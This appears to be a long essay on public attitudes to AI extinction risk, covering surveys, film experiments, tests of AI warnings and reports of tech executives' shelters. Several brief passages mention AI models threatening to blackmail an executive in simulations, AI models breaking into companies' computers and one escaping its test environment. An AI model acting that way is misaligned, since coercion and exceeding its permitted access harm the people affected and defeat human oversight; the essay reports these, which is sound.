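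*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about eight common stories of what AI might do. One was that AI might make computers more powerful than people. Among those who had heard of AI, 44% recognised this story from the media or conversation. In the same group, 45% were concerned by it and 7% excited, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% unlikely. It was less familiar and less worrying than the idea that people would come to rely too much on machines that replaced them.

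The survey asked 622 people to describe AI in their own words, but it did not test whether films had any effect. A quarter mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, most often the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. That is fewer than one might expect, though people often forget where they got an idea.

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two whole films. Twenty-nine saw *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, and 27 saw a science-fiction film without robots. Those who saw the robot film scored one point higher on a five-point scale for having a clear idea of what such robots could do, and the difference was nearly as large two weeks later. The two groups found their films equally absorbing, so absorption can't explain the difference.

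Willingness to use a care robot differed by only 0.16 points between the groups, and with so few students the true effect could have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of nearly two-thirds. Appel and colleagues stress an indirect path, in which students with a clearer idea of robots were more likely to feel that robots fitted their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But they randomised only the film, so the later steps are correlations. *Robot & Frank* is also a gentle comedy, and a film about machines exterminating people might leave viewers with an equally clear idea of robots but much less willing to use one.

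### Why frightening stories can go with enthusiasm

A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of two technologies that do not yet exist, mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live there). The survey divided people into four levels of science-fiction viewing, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other differences, each step up in viewing went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading on a five-point scale, and 0.16 points more for terraforming. If frightening science fiction simply made people afraid of technology, the most frequent viewers should have been the least supportive.

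Plenty of the fiction is grim. In one *Black Mirror* episode, a man keeps uploaded minds as imprisoned servants. The simplest explanation for the enthusiasm is self-selection, because people who choose science fiction probably already liked technology. News about science and technology, which is usually less frightening, was more strongly associated with support for both inventions than fiction was, as one would expect if interest in the subject were the underlying cause.

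Familiarity may also play a part. The students who saw *Robot & Frank* could name things a care robot might do for an elderly person, and people are unlikely to want a machine if they have no idea what it is for. A story can also make a technology look achievable. Someone who watches a film about a menacing invention may remember that it worked and decide that a careful company could avoid the mistakes in the plot. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality, helped raise interest in building the technology. In the 2024 survey, people who felt more immersed in science fiction were also more likely to expect mind uploading and terraforming to happen.

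Someone who thinks AI will be extremely powerful can reasonably be both enthusiastic about it and afraid of it. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, people who found on-screen AI realistic were much more optimistic about AI's future than people who didn't, and if anything slightly more likely to believe in a takeover. YouGov's finding that frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than non-users fits this pattern. A researcher who measures only support for a technology therefore can't tell whether a film has also made people think it dangerous.

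### Do films create the fear, or make it look silly?

The studies give little support to the claim that decades of stories about murderous robots have taught the public to fear AI, which some opponents of AI regulation use to argue that lawmakers should discount that fear. The "killer robots" label did not increase opposition, and Young and Carpenter noted in Good Authority that few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their views. Most gave moral or tactical reasons.

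Films also don't easily explain the polls since 2023. Concern about AI ending humanity fell and then rose again, while the films people had grown up with stayed roughly the same. Liberals and conservatives had grown up with the same films, yet a divide opened between them as only liberals became more worried.

Fiction could still account for the starting level of fear, but the existing evidence can't show whether it does. Surveys detect the effect of films by comparing people who have seen more of them with people who have seen fewer. If nearly every adult has absorbed the idea of a machine uprising from films, jokes or newspaper illustrations, there is no unexposed group to compare them with, and surveys would miss an effect that everyone shares. Without a century of robot stories, far fewer people might find human extinction from AI thinkable. That would not make the fear mistaken, because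 whether AI could kill everyone depends on what the systems can do and how well people can control them.

The rival complaint is that films make a real danger look ridiculous. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a focus group participant who first learned of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it to be "a fantasy world". A commenter on Carpenter's post in Duck of Minerva worried that comic-book language would make autonomous weapons easier to dismiss. Carpenter replied that the wording test was meant to check for both possibilities, and that the label had little effect either way. Some people may have become more alarmed and others less, with the two effects cancelling out in the average. There is better evidence that the label affected journalists, since Carpenter reports that it helped the campaign get media coverage.

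Films more plausibly influence which danger people picture. A quarter of the British descriptions of AI mentioned robots, and in the American survey of 2020 "robot" or "android" was the most common one-word description, at 37%. The AI models that broke into other companies' computers in July 2026 had no bodies, so someone who pictures dangerous AI as an armed robot might not connect those incidents with the danger they had seen on screen. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes specialists with a related worry, that superintelligence makes such a good story that it draws attention away from more pressing problems. That is a judgment about what the public should worry about, and the polls do not suggest that fear of extinction has displaced ordinary concerns.

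A better test would randomly assign adults to watch a frightening AI film or an equally gripping film about something else, then ask about extinction, salience and regulation that day and several weeks later. Researchers would need about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the 2016 meta-analysis's average for beliefs, or about 1,000 in each if the effect were as small as the average for health stories.

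Such experiments were a small part of the field until recently. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI up to early 2025. About one in eight used survey experiments, and almost none of the empirical studies covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The surveys by Nader, Cave, Young and their colleagues all came before ChatGPT, so their respondents were comparing films with voice assistants and self-driving cars. Somebody who sees an AI film in 2026 may already work with AI models and have read news of one escaping its test environment. A film might influence such a viewer less, because they have other sources to go on, or more, because the plot no longer seems far-fetched.

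## What reading or hearing a real warning does to opinion

Real warnings are easier to test than films, because a researcher can give someone an article and question them a few minutes later. In most experiments on AI warnings, people become somewhat more worried. The evidence that the worry lasts, or that many people act on it, is much weaker.

### How far one reading or one talk moves people

Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" worry that human-like wording misleads the public about what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans with no background in computing through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person one of five packets of articles. Each packet was seven or eight pages long. Four were neutral explainers about language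 models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer wording.

The fifth packet, on catastrophic risk, contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on how AI could cause a catastrophe, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which a Claude model threatened to blackmail an executive. The analysis covered the 815 people who passed a reading test, but only 97 had read the risk packet.

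Human-like wording made little or no difference to opinions. People who read that nobody understands how models "think" gave much the same answers as people who read about "the mechanisms behind them". The risk packet lowered the average rating of AI's impact on society from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where higher scores are more positive, as if 40 in every 100 readers had moved down one point. It also lowered confidence in what safety testing can achieve from 2.17 to 1.85 on a five-point scale.

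Hou and colleagues call their result on fear of losing control of AI inconclusive, but their design may have hidden an effect. They asked different questions before and after the reading. One question beforehand was whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to agree with, and one afterward was whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, so comparing the risk packet's readers with the other four groups is more informative than comparing answers before and after.

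| Average change on a five-point scale | Risk packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing is effective | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Agreement about losing control fell least among people who read the risk packet, so they probably finished more worried than they would otherwise have been. The gap was only 0.15 to 0.27 points compared with people who read neutral articles about language models. Measured against that same group, the packet's other two effects look somewhat larger than the before-and-after figures suggest.

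None of those questions mentioned extinction, but Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, did ask about it in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived existential risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect would have been larger if readers had not also found the article less credible. Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect" and says it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. With only one article for each tone, some other difference between the articles could also explain the results.

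The audience at the Harvard event of March 2026 heard a much longer warning. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may be better placed to interpret human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people they could track, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept the same one.

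Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. The 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised theirs by 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered them. The 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by an average of 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups had started with similar estimates, so the better-informed people did not simply have less room to rise. The obvious explanation is that the arguments were new only to the newcomers. However, the organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and people whose views had just changed a lot may have decided that they had known very little before.

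There was no comparison group, and the speaker is an author of both the book and the paper. People may also have given higher answers to please the speaker after spending an hour with them, though the survey was anonymous. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the matched results. Because the audience had chosen to come, the six-point rise is a poor guide to how the same hour would affect a random sample of adults.

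### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an argument that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that members of Britain's House of Lords have also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The concern is that attention is limited, so talk of extinction leaves less for biased algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs. Some critics add that this distraction suits the technology companies.

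Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. They then asked what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the results that look good.

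The extinction headlines raised the belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The belief that AI could cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second of these increases was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. Neither experiment showed the fall that would be expected if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

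One result does suggest that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, people who saw the headlines gave ratings 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 points higher. The simple average of the two results is a fall of 0.16 points, which could well be chance. If there is a distraction effect, it is small.

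Whichever headlines they saw, people also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. They may have given a high score to anything that sounded serious.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary from the side that takes extinction seriously, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. The critics' complaint is largely about those institutions, so settling it would take evidence on hearings, budgets and news coverage. Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current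 AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

### Which warnings people say would make them act

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk ranked last, covered action as well as worry. The 1,063 American participants picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. The test recorded only people's predictions about their own behaviour. It also had no control group that saw no message, so it cannot show whether even the highest-ranked messages would have led to any action.

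The paper is partly a campaign plan. Its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They think AI could cause human extinction and want enough public pressure to get it regulated. They hope that laws passed in response to familiar harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, would require testing and audits that also guard against catastrophe. The result supports that strategy, which is a reason to check it carefully, but it is unwelcome to anyone who shares their fears and would rather campaign on extinction directly.

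Each theme had so few messages that one weak message could sharply lower its average. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, while the other two messages did neither well nor badly. Existential risk might have scored higher with different messages, but it ranked last or second to last among most demographic groups, so rewording alone would probably not raise it above jobs.

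Coming first is also less impressive than it sounds. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

A larger experiment suggests that this gap is real. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some, chosen at random, read a fictitious politician's warning that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. The warning was not about extinction. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the warning raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. It did not significantly affect people's willingness to sign a petition. A jobs message can therefore outperform an extinction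 message in a direct comparison without making more people willing to act.

### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages are weak. These explanations rest mostly on research about other subjects, but some of the team's own findings are relevant to each one.

The researchers first propose that people avoid reminders of death. Terror management theory holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, and so dismiss the message. But the strongest public reaction the researchers found was to news about death, specifically suicides linked to chatbots. In their message test, weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, though both involve mass death. Americans also watched *The Day After* despite its subject. The experiments on AI warnings count against the theory too, since people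 who read about catastrophe generally became more worried. The only sign of resistance in those experiments was that readers found Johanna's frightening article less credible, and this did not cancel the effect.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. The bias is well established, and experiments have found it even in highly educated people who know about it. It could easily lead someone to think that dangerous AI is further off than it is. But the same person should also underestimate how quickly AI will take over people's work, yet jobs was the most successful theme. The bias might therefore explain why people are sceptical of short timelines, but not why one AI danger ranks first and another last.

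A better explanation is that people engage more with things they can relate to themselves. Jobs and children are closer to most people's lives than a machine takeover. But the research behind this idea is mainly about how people remember information more easily when they have connected it to their own lives, and remembering a message is not the same as acting on it. The explanation also fits some of the details badly. People aged 65 and over were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, though many of them must have retired, and messages about children came second among people who are not parents.

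The researchers suggest that older people may have been thinking of their grandchildren. The theory would then have to cover harm to anyone a person cares about or can easily imagine, and it is hard to think of a result that would contradict it. The researchers stretch it similarly for *The Day After*, arguing that nuclear war felt real in 1983 because people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War.

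A simpler explanation is that people think job losses are much more likely than extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that Americans rated existential outcomes as less likely within ten years than present harms, which included job losses. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people how likely they think each danger is before showing them the messages. If people who think extinction is likely still rank it last, perceived likelihood is not the main reason for the ranking.

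### How a warning can raise worry and mobilise few people

Opinions are easy to change, but acting on them takes time. In the three-country experiment, about 43% of participants said they would sign a Change.org petition, but only about 3% of all participants did, even though the survey included a link to it.

Suppose a warning about extinction raised the share of people willing to sign a petition by 5 percentage points, which would be a good result for one article. Among 1,000 readers, that is 50 more willing people. If one in 14 of them actually signed, the warning would produce three or four extra signatures. A large enough survey would easily detect the change in opinion, but the petition's organiser might not notice the extra signatures.

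A rise in perceived risk may also fail to change what a person thinks they should do. Someone at Harvard whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% already had ample reason to act at 50%. If they were doing nothing, they may have thought that nothing they did would help, and a more alarming estimate would not change that belief. After watching *The Day After*, people had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent nuclear war. In Johanna's experiment, people's support for regulation seemed to depend even more on how effective they expected it to be than on how afraid they felt. People also need reason to believe that action can help, which a campaign that only frightens them does not provide.

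A warning can still be useful if it doesn't move the average person. A message that has no effect on 98 people in 100 but turns the other two into committed activists could build a movement, though it would do badly in a test of average appeal. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, including themselves, to act. They regard that community as unusual, which it may be, but social movements usually start with unusual people.

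### How long the effects last

Nobody knows how long warnings about extinction affect opinion. Hou and colleagues took their final measurements on the same day as the warning, as did Kestin and Soares. Hoes and Gilardi recruited new people for each experiment and excluded earlier participants, so they could not follow anyone over time.

The best evidence comes from the warning about jobs. Battiston and colleagues re-surveyed 2,991 participants about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views between those who had read one of the statements and those who had read none. If the participants were spread evenly across the four groups, a follow-up of that size would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect had it fully persisted, but could easily have missed an effect that had shrunk to 3 points. The American election and the collapse of the German government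 also fell between the two surveys, and either could have outweighed the effect of a short text about automation.

The effects of films and television dramas, by contrast, hardly faded in the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled. This may be because a drama holds people's attention for much longer than a three-paragraph political statement, but the two kinds of study differ in too many other ways to be sure. The articles used by Hou and colleagues and the Harvard event fall somewhere in between. Following up their participants after a month would have been inexpensive and would have shown much more about how long the effects last.

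Real warnings also get repeated. Someone who saw Coxon's posts in September 2026 probably later saw interviews, replies from politicians and arguments among friends. Repetition could sustain an effect that would otherwise disappear within weeks. It could also tire people or expose them to rebuttals that an experiment leaves out.

### Does the rise in concern in 2026 overturn the 2025 conclusion?

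In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that communication centred on existential risk had failed to mobilise people in a sustained way. They also saw no strong evidence that public concern about such risks was growing. The second claim is now out of date, because YouGov has since recorded a large rise in concern among liberals.

The rise in worry about extinction is a serious problem for the strongest version of the researchers' psychological argument, that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about it. People who could not engage with the idea probably would not have become more worried about it. But part of the rise may have come from anger about jobs or data centres, which would fit the researchers' view that people come to worry about the larger danger through more familiar ones.

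Their claim about mobilisation has held up better so far. As recently as June 2026, few of the voters who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue. This finding predates the September warnings, so it cannot show whether they mobilised voters when earlier warnings had not.

The warnings of 2026 also differed from the messages in the 2025 test. They came after AI models had broken into real companies' systems, and one came from a researcher who had given up a job to speak out. The researchers who ran the test thought extinction messages lacked concrete events like these, with people in them. Who delivers a warning also matters, and the test was not designed to measure that. Repeating it with messages about the July break-ins would show whether extinction still comes last. A better experiment would show each person one message or none, then offer them a real petition and count the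 signatures.

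## Stories of the powerful saving themselves, and what readers can infer from them

Audiences judge powerful people by what they do about a danger as well as what they say. Stories of elite self-protection, in fiction or journalism, are about people with wealth or high office who prepare to survive a disaster that others will not. Journalists have reported such preparations by several technology billionaires, including some who build AI. But few of these reports are mainly about AI, and a shelter is weak evidence of what its owner believes.

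### The plot in fiction

Near the end of Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a nuclear war started by a rogue American general is about to make the Earth's surface uninhabitable. The president's scientific adviser proposes sending several hundred thousand people down mine shafts for about a century. A computer would choose them for youth, health, fertility and useful skills, but the adviser adds that top politicians and officers must go too, and that there should be ten women to every man. The men in the room come to like the idea, and one general starts to worry that the Soviet Union will end up with more mine shafts. Kubrick satirizes the people in charge, who see a personal opportunity in a disaster they caused and plan to continue the arms race underground.

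The American government did have such a plan. In 1958, under President Eisenhower, it began building a shelter large enough for every member of Congress beneath a West Virginia resort, and kept it secret for more than thirty years.

In Roland Emmerich's *2012* (2009), the leading governments learn that the Earth's crust is about to break up and secretly build giant arks in the Himalayas. They choose some of the passengers and sell other places for a billion euros each, and people who try to reveal the project are murdered. The American president stays behind to die with the public. As the flood approaches, a government geologist persuades the other leaders to open the gates to a crowd left outside. The film objects to the secrecy and the sale of places, not to the arks themselves, and lets the leaders redeem themselves by taking more people aboard. In *Don't Look Up* (2021), the president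 and a billionaire also escape, but the film doesn't redeem them.

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) presents escape as less clearly wrong. An alien fleet will reach Earth in about four centuries, and governments outlaw plans to flee because nobody can agree on who would get to leave. An officer who thinks defeat is certain eventually steals a warship and runs. A single alien probe then destroys almost all of humanity's other warships, and the crews who got away kill one another for fuel and spare parts until only two ships are left. The ban treats everyone equally but leaves humanity with no planned refuge, and the few people who escape survive by murder.

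Naomi Alderman's novel *The Future* (2023) comes closest to current arguments about technology companies. Three technology billionaires own secret bunkers and rely on software to warn them of a catastrophe before anyone else. When the alert comes, they flee and end up on a remote island, believing civilisation has collapsed. People close to them, including an assistant and a wife, have faked the catastrophe to get them out of the way, a plan that works only because all three are willing to leave everyone else behind. The plotters then use the companies' money and power to undo some of the damage.

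None of these stories portrays people as bad just for wanting to live. The characters they portray most harshly helped cause the disaster or hid it from others while they prepared. Readers can ask whether real executives have done either, but news reports often don't contain the answer.

### What journalists have established

Much of the coverage goes back to a 2017 New Yorker article for which Evan Osnos interviewed wealthy Americans preparing for disaster. Steve Huffman, the chief executive of Reddit, had laser eye surgery partly so he wouldn't need glasses after a catastrophe, and kept motorcycles, guns and food. Huffman worried about a temporary collapse of government, whatever the cause. He traced the worry to *Deep Impact*, a 1998 film about a comet. The government in the film fills most of its shelter by lottery, but Huffman remembered the people stuck in traffic and decided he needed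 a motorcycle.

Osnos also visited a former nuclear missile silo in Kansas that a developer had turned into 12 luxury apartments, with full floors advertised at $3 million. The developer said he had sold every unit but his own. One buyer feared "social conflict".

The best-known number in this coverage came from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Osnos asked him what share of Silicon Valley billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", meaning a hideaway in the United States or abroad. Hoffman guessed "fifty-plus per cent", but added that part of the motive was wanting a holiday home. He was well connected, but the figure was still a guess, and it covered hideaways that were not bunkers. Hoffman did mention AI, but as a cause of unrest. He had heard several people worry that the country would turn on Silicon Valley as AI took jobs.

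Douglas Rushkoff's story is more lurid and harder to check. The media theorist first told it in *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2018), where he wrote that the year before, someone had offered him about half a professor's annual salary to speak at a private resort. *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2022) gives a fuller account, in which the audience was five men from technology investing and hedge funds, at least two of them billionaires, who asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. In an interview with WBUR (2022), Rushkoff recalled that they also asked about islands, settlements at sea and space.

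The head of a brokerage firm, who had nearly finished an underground bunker, asked how to keep control of armed guards after "the event". The group discussed combination locks on the food, "disciplinary collars" for the guards, and robots to replace them. Rushkoff's examples of "the event" include environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, a virus and a malicious computer hack, but not an AI takeover. Rushkoff does not name the five men, so outsiders cannot confirm what they said or how seriously they meant it.

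In 2016, Sam Altman listed his stockpile in a New Yorker profile quoted by SFist (2016): guns, gold, antibiotics, water, gas masks and land at Big Sur in California. He first described the danger of a lethal synthetic virus, then named an attack by AI and nuclear war over scarce resources as the "other most popular scenarios". If a pandemic came, he planned to fly to New Zealand with the investor Peter Thiel.

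RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* reports that Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days in the country, and later applied for permission to build a large complex set into the hills of the South Island. The application was rejected because of the complex's effect on the landscape.

Altman has since played the preparations down. In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a 2023 article in The Atlantic, he said of the stockpile remark, "I wish I hadn't said it", and attributed it to a boyhood love of survival skills. Later that year, the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern asked him on stage about a bunker, and he answered that he had "structures" but not a bunker, according to Business Insider. By 2025, in a conversation about war, he was describing them as reinforced concrete basements, which he still did not consider a bunker, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals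 his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'*.

A 2023 Wired investigation, summarised in Fortune by Smith (2024), found building plans for Mark Zuckerberg's shelter on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The plans showed an underground space of about 465 square metres, with its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch and what looked like a blast-resistant door. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that it was "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement". Workers had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some told Wired anonymously that they suspected a post-apocalyptic bunker or even an underground city. They were speculating, and the secrecy may have prompted some of the speculation.

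Protection from storms is a more ordinary explanation for the shelter. A spokesperson for Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pointed out that the county encourages homeowners to build shelters and once gave tax breaks for hurricane-proof rooms, according to The News. Scrimgeour, who reported the story for Wired, called it a "storm shelter" in an interview with Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025). The blast-resistant door and escape hatch suggest more caution than an ordinary basement would, but they do not show which danger the owner had in mind. The estate has kept growing, and Fortune (2026) puts Zuckerberg's land on Kauai at more than 2,300 acres.

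Only the report about Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ties a bunker directly to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao quotes people who were present when Sutskever told staff in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". According to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), he explained that the technology would be so powerful that governments everywhere would want it, and the scientists would need protection. The bunker he described was therefore meant to protect them from other people rather than from the AI. Entry would be optional. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI replied to the reporters' request for comment. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* notes that it is unclear who "we" were, and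 none of these reports says that anyone built the bunker.

### How the stories grow

Later versions of these reports are often more dramatic and more focused on AI. The Atlantic article described Altman's supplies as being for use "in case AI attacks", though AI was only one of the dangers on the 2016 list. The full headline of The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* adds "In Case AI Takes Over". By October 2025, Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* was describing the stockpile in the present tense, as a resource for an AI-inflicted armageddon. It quoted only the nine-year-old remark as evidence and left out Altman's later comments.

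The same has happened to other details. Hoffman's guess about Silicon Valley billionaires became a claim about half of the super-wealthy in the BBC's version. Rushkoff's "disciplinary collars" became shock collars in RTÉ's article, which correctly gives $270 million as the estimated cost of Zuckerberg's whole compound but later refers to "spending $270m on a bunker". Each change is small, but someone who reads only the latest version could easily believe that AI executives in general have built bunkers to hide from their own products.

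### Four readings of a shelter

A reader who learns that an AI executive owns a shelter might conclude that the executive sincerely fears the danger, is abandoning everyone else, is advertising their own importance, or is taking an ordinary precaution. More than one of these can be true.

Sincere fear would be the best explanation if the preparations were private, suited to the danger, and expensive enough for the owner to notice. The evidence would be especially strong if people inside AI companies started buying refuges after alarming test results that the public had not yet heard about. Sutskever's remark is fairly good evidence of fear because he made it to staff, not the press. The contingency plans that Coxon described among Anthropic employees would be better evidence if anyone could confirm them, since researchers have less money to spare than billionaires. Altman's stockpile is weaker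 evidence because he told a journalist about it and, in 2023, put the chance of an existential calamity "closer to the 0.5 than the 50" per cent.

The amount a billionaire spends on a shelter is poor evidence of how worried they are. Someone with $200 billion who spends $20 million on a shelter gives up the same share of their wealth as a household with $200,000 that spends $20 on a smoke alarm, and people don't usually infer much about a household's state of mind from a purchase like that.

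Whether a shelter's owner is abandoning everyone else depends mostly on what they do outside the shelter. The accusation would be strong against an executive who hid what they knew about a danger, fought rules that would protect other people, or cut safety work while fortifying a home. Harrison Dupré makes the accusation without such evidence, concluding that the billionaires driving the AI race have all they need "to ride the consequences of their own actions out". Altman, for example, told The Atlantic that the world needed an international body to oversee AI, like the one for atomic energy. An interview is weak evidence, though, and lobbying records and safety budgets would settle more than either the interview or the gas masks. The men in Rushkoff's story fit the accusation better than anyone else in this coverage. They rolled their eyes when Rushkoff suggested that they win their guards'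 loyalty by treating them as friends now.

The suspicion of advertising fits public statements about AI's power much better than it fits shelters. Vince Lynch, who runs the AI company IV.AI, told the BBC that talk of AGI was "great marketing", and *Warum verbreiten Tech-CEOs die KI-Weltuntergangsszenarien?* (Knuchel, 2026) offers six theories of why technology executives voice doomsday scenarios. Somebody who wanted to advertise with a bunker would presumably publicize it, perhaps by showing journalists around or mentioning it when raising money. Zuckerberg instead bound the builders to silence and described the result as a basement, Altman regretted bringing the subject up, and Sutskever's remark reached the public through Hao's sources.

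Seeing these preparations as ordinary insurance explains the most with the fewest assumptions. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, told Osnos that wealthy technologists prepare in the same way for an unlikely event with a very bad outcome. A shelter is also useful against hurricanes and kidnappers. Many people who aren't rich prepare too. RTÉ cites an estimate by the US government's disaster agency that 20 million Americans consider themselves preppers.

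If insurance explains the shelters, rich people should buy them whatever they think about AI. There is a little evidence that they do. Rising S, a Texas company, told Business Insider that customers had ordered 200 of its 232 high-end bunkers in the five years up to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That is one seller's account of its own sales, but it suggests that sales boomed for reasons other than AI. A better test would compare AI executives with equally rich people in property or retail. If the AI executives owned no more shelters than the others, readers could not infer anything about AI from their shelters.

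### How far a shelter should change a reader's mind

In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 executives fear a catastrophe. Half of those 300 own a shelter. So do 30% of the other 700, because shelters have other uses.

| | Own a shelter | Do not own one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear a catastrophe | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Do not fear one | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

*Invented numbers.*

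Of the 360 shelter owners, about 42% (150) fear a catastrophe. A reader who learns that an executive owns a shelter should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the executive is afraid from 30% to 42%. The owner is still more likely than not to be unafraid, even though frightened executives are much more likely than the others to own a shelter.

The result depends heavily on how many unafraid people own shelters. If only 5% of them did, there would be 35 unafraid owners instead of 210, and an owner would have an 81% chance of being afraid. Innocent reasons for owning a shelter, such as wanting a holiday home or a hurricane room, therefore make ownership weaker evidence of fear.

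Owning a shelter could even be evidence against fear of AI in particular. Suppose that 100 of the 300 frightened executives mainly fear AI and believe no shelter would help, so 30% of them own one, the same rate as among people with no fear. The other 200 fear things like war or a pandemic, and 60% of them own shelters. The totals in the table stay the same, but only 30 of the 360 owners, about 8%, mainly fear AI, compared with 10% of all executives.

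### Does a private refuge weaken the motive to prevent disaster?

Osnos argued that fear is healthy when it leads people to prevent a disaster, and that survivalism among the wealthy is a form of withdrawal. Part of the worry is that executives and investors, who can do more than most people to reduce the risks of technology, may try less hard if they expect to escape the consequences.

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of killing an executive, and a costly safety measure would cut that risk by 5 percentage points, to 5%. If the executive has a refuge that works 60% of the time, their risk is already down to 4%, and the measure would cut it by only 2 points, to 2%. The measure is then less than half as valuable to the executive, while everyone without a refuge still needs it just as much.

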